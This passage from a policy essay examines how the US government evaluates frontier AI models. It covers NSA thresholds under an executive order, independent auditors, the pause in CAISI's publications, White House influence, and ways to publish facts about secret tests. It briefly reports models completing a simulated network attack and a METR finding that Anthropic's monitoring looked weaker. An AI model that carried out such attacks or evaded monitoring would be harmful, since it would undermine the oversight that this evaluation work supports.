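Executive Order 14409 raises a similar question inside the government, because it lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both set the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decide which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that this leaves nobody with the expertise to catch the agency's errors. For example, if the NSA set its threshold too high, it would let dangerous models through, and no outside assessor would be there to point this out.

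Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint some of its federally funded research centers (FFRDCs) to assess the models, while government agencies would still make the final decision. The government already approves cloud services in a similar way. The candidates are MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute, a MITRE center for national security engineering, and the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, and limits on their outside work keep them from depending on AI companies for money.

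The proposal would make the assessors independent of the companies but less independent of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors. The NSA also sponsors one of the four candidates, the Center for Communications and Computing, so that center would be a poor choice for checking the NSA's judgments. An assessor with a different sponsor would be more convincing, and Congress could require the NSA to explain in writing whenever it rejected the assessor's advice. The assessor would also have to finish within the 30 days or less that the government has with each model.

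The order also gives no public criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that receive covered models early. Liu wants NIST to publish criteria based on what the partners do. Publishing these would be easier than publishing the NSA's hacking threshold, because they wouldn't have to reveal anything about the classified tests.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a different plan, in which a new federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors, oversee them and decide which auditor examines which company. Companies that joined would pay fees into a system that funds the audits. Similarly, the accountants who audit American public companies answer to an independent board overseen by the government. One reason for relying on private auditors is that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to stay independent.

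The most useful part of the plan is that companies would not choose their own auditors, so an auditor would no longer have to please a client to win its next job. The plan's main weakness is that joining is voluntary. A company that expected a bad audit could stay out, and if enough companies did, the clearinghouse could run short of money. Congress could solve both problems by making the fee compulsory for developers above a certain size.

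The auditors promised under the White House accord are much closer to the old model. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the voluntary accord on September 29, 2026. On December 3, the White House said the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

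The companies therefore have 28 days to hire auditors, a month before the standards are due. Because the companies will do the hiring themselves, the auditors will have a reason to please them, which is the incentive the clearinghouse is supposed to remove. The accord could still produce useful audits if the January standards guarantee auditors access to staff and records and require them to publish their conclusions. In November, the Associated Press reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance.

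### What happened to publication at CAISI

In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources for this. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. On November 8, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News said the center had stopped publishing its research.

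The center has continued to publish some work. Its 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated July 8, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed on July 23. NIST's list also includes a report on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, and guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing. The draft on measuring uplift came out on November 24, after the Associated Press story.

All the assessments of named models on the list since June are of Chinese models. The last full assessment of an American company's model on the list dates from late 2024, although CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. The center had published little about American models even before the reported pause, so the pause may have changed less than the headlines suggested.

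This pattern has ordinary reasons. The center has a mandate to assess foreign models, and it can test open-weight ones without asking their developers. American companies share unreleased models voluntarily and might stop if the results became public. As a result, the public learns about the faults of foreign models from the government but has to rely mostly on American companies to report faults in their own. This could give the public a wrong overall impression even if every report is accurate.

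The center's reports do include American models for comparison. In the Kimi K3 assessment, NIST reported that four released models with closed weights completed the full attack on the simulated company network, and that the two strongest did so in six and seven of ten attempts. This significant information about American models appeared only because the institutes needed something to compare with a Chinese model.

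### Reporting to the White House

It has also become less clear whom the center reports to. In October, Reuters relayed a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the center. They were Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to the November story on ABC News, two former government officials said the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

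The White House was also creating its own body, the "Super Intelligence Force", which President Trump announced on October 4, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, which has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Government Executive.

Supporters of a closer connection to the White House argue that it could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The center has $10 million a year and an acting director, so it would benefit from both. The White House can also get other agencies to lend experts or act on a finding, which a small office inside NIST cannot. ASCI benefited from this kind of attention. Reis had the backing of an urgent presidential decision when he asked for money and when he visited IBM's chief executive.

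Opponents fear that officials will alter or withhold the center's findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh, one of the critics in the Associated Press story, co-wrote the clearinghouse proposal and so has an alternative to promote. But the concern doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith. The White House has promised to ensure continued American leadership in AI, and staff who answer to officials with that goal may hesitate to report that an American model is dangerous, or may understate the danger.

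The laboratory directors' yearly letters show that reporting directly to the president can be compatible with candor, but the law protects both the letters and the directors who write them. An informal arrangement has no such protection. If a White House official asked CAISSI's staff in a meeting to soften a conclusion, there might be no earlier version to compare it with.

Congress could let the center report to the White House and still protect its findings. The director would sign each assessment of a major model and send it to the president and the relevant congressional committees at the same time, classified where necessary. Officials could attach comments but not edit the text. This would cost almost nothing and preserve the influence that supporters want.

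### What an evaluator can publish about secret tests

Evaluators keep many of their tasks secret, either to prevent leaks or because the tasks are dangerous. But an evaluation includes much more than its tasks, and most of the rest can be public.

| Part of the evaluation | Publish it? | Main reason or precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the threshold | Yes, before testing | Nobody can move the threshold after seeing the score |
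| Number of tasks, attempts and tokens | Yes | Readers can judge the uncertainty |
| Scores | Usually | Delay them if they would direct attackers to an unrepaired flaw |
| Example tasks | After retiring them | Developers gain little from training on them |
| Current tasks and answers | No | Outside experts can inspect a sample |
| Full records of the model's attempts | Rarely | They often reveal the tasks |
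| What the evaluator left out, and at whose request | Yes | Readers can judge how much the omissions matter |

The Kimi K3 assessment shows how much an evaluator can publish about a test environment that outsiders cannot inspect. NIST described the main features of its simulated company network and test: about 20 computers on four connected networks, 32 steps in the attack, and ten attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens each. It also reported what the simulation lacked. Readers can use these details to work out how uncertain a single success in ten attempts is, but an attacker learns almost nothing from them about how to complete the 32 steps.

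Evaluators can also combine results from many secret tasks on one scale. On the scale that the institutes used, a gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of completing a task by ten, which would raise an even chance of success to about 91 percent. Readers can then compare models without seeing any of the tasks, although a combined score can hide a model's strength in one dangerous area.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines the results of two years of testing. The UK government cautioned that the report covered only what models could do in controlled tests, and was not a prediction or an assessment of real-world risks. Reports like this can show the public how fast AI is improving while protecting companies' secrets. They are less useful to an official who has to decide about a particular model.

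When even the threshold is classified, as under Executive Order 14409, an evaluator can later prove that the threshold did not change. Before the test, the evaluator should put the threshold, the tasks and a long random number in a file and publish the file's hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the contents. Changing one word produces a different hash, and nobody can work backward from the hash to the text. The random number prevents someone from guessing a simple threshold, such as "50 percent", and checking whether its hash matches. An inspector with clearance can later recalculate the hash and confirm that the file is the original.

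Outside experts can check secret tasks by sampling them. Suppose an evaluator has 200 tasks and lets an auditor choose 50 at random. If 11 of the 200 were faulty, the chance of the sample including none of them would be only about 4 percent. An auditor who finds no faults can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that at most 10 of the tasks, or 5 percent, are faulty. If 30 percent were faulty, as OpenAI estimated for SWE-Bench Pro, the sample would contain about 15 faulty tasks. The evaluator can publish the auditor's count of faulty tasks without revealing any of the tasks.

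An institute should also keep a public list of the models it has tested, with dates, even when it cannot publish the results. Outsiders could infer from CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations that unpublished work existed, but not which companies' models it covered. With a list, Congress could see, for example, if the center had tested six American models in a year and published nothing about any of them.

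When an evaluator withholds evidence, it can still tell readers whether that evidence makes the result look better or worse. METR did this in October when it reported that the hidden examples made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker, so readers knew which way to adjust their opinion.
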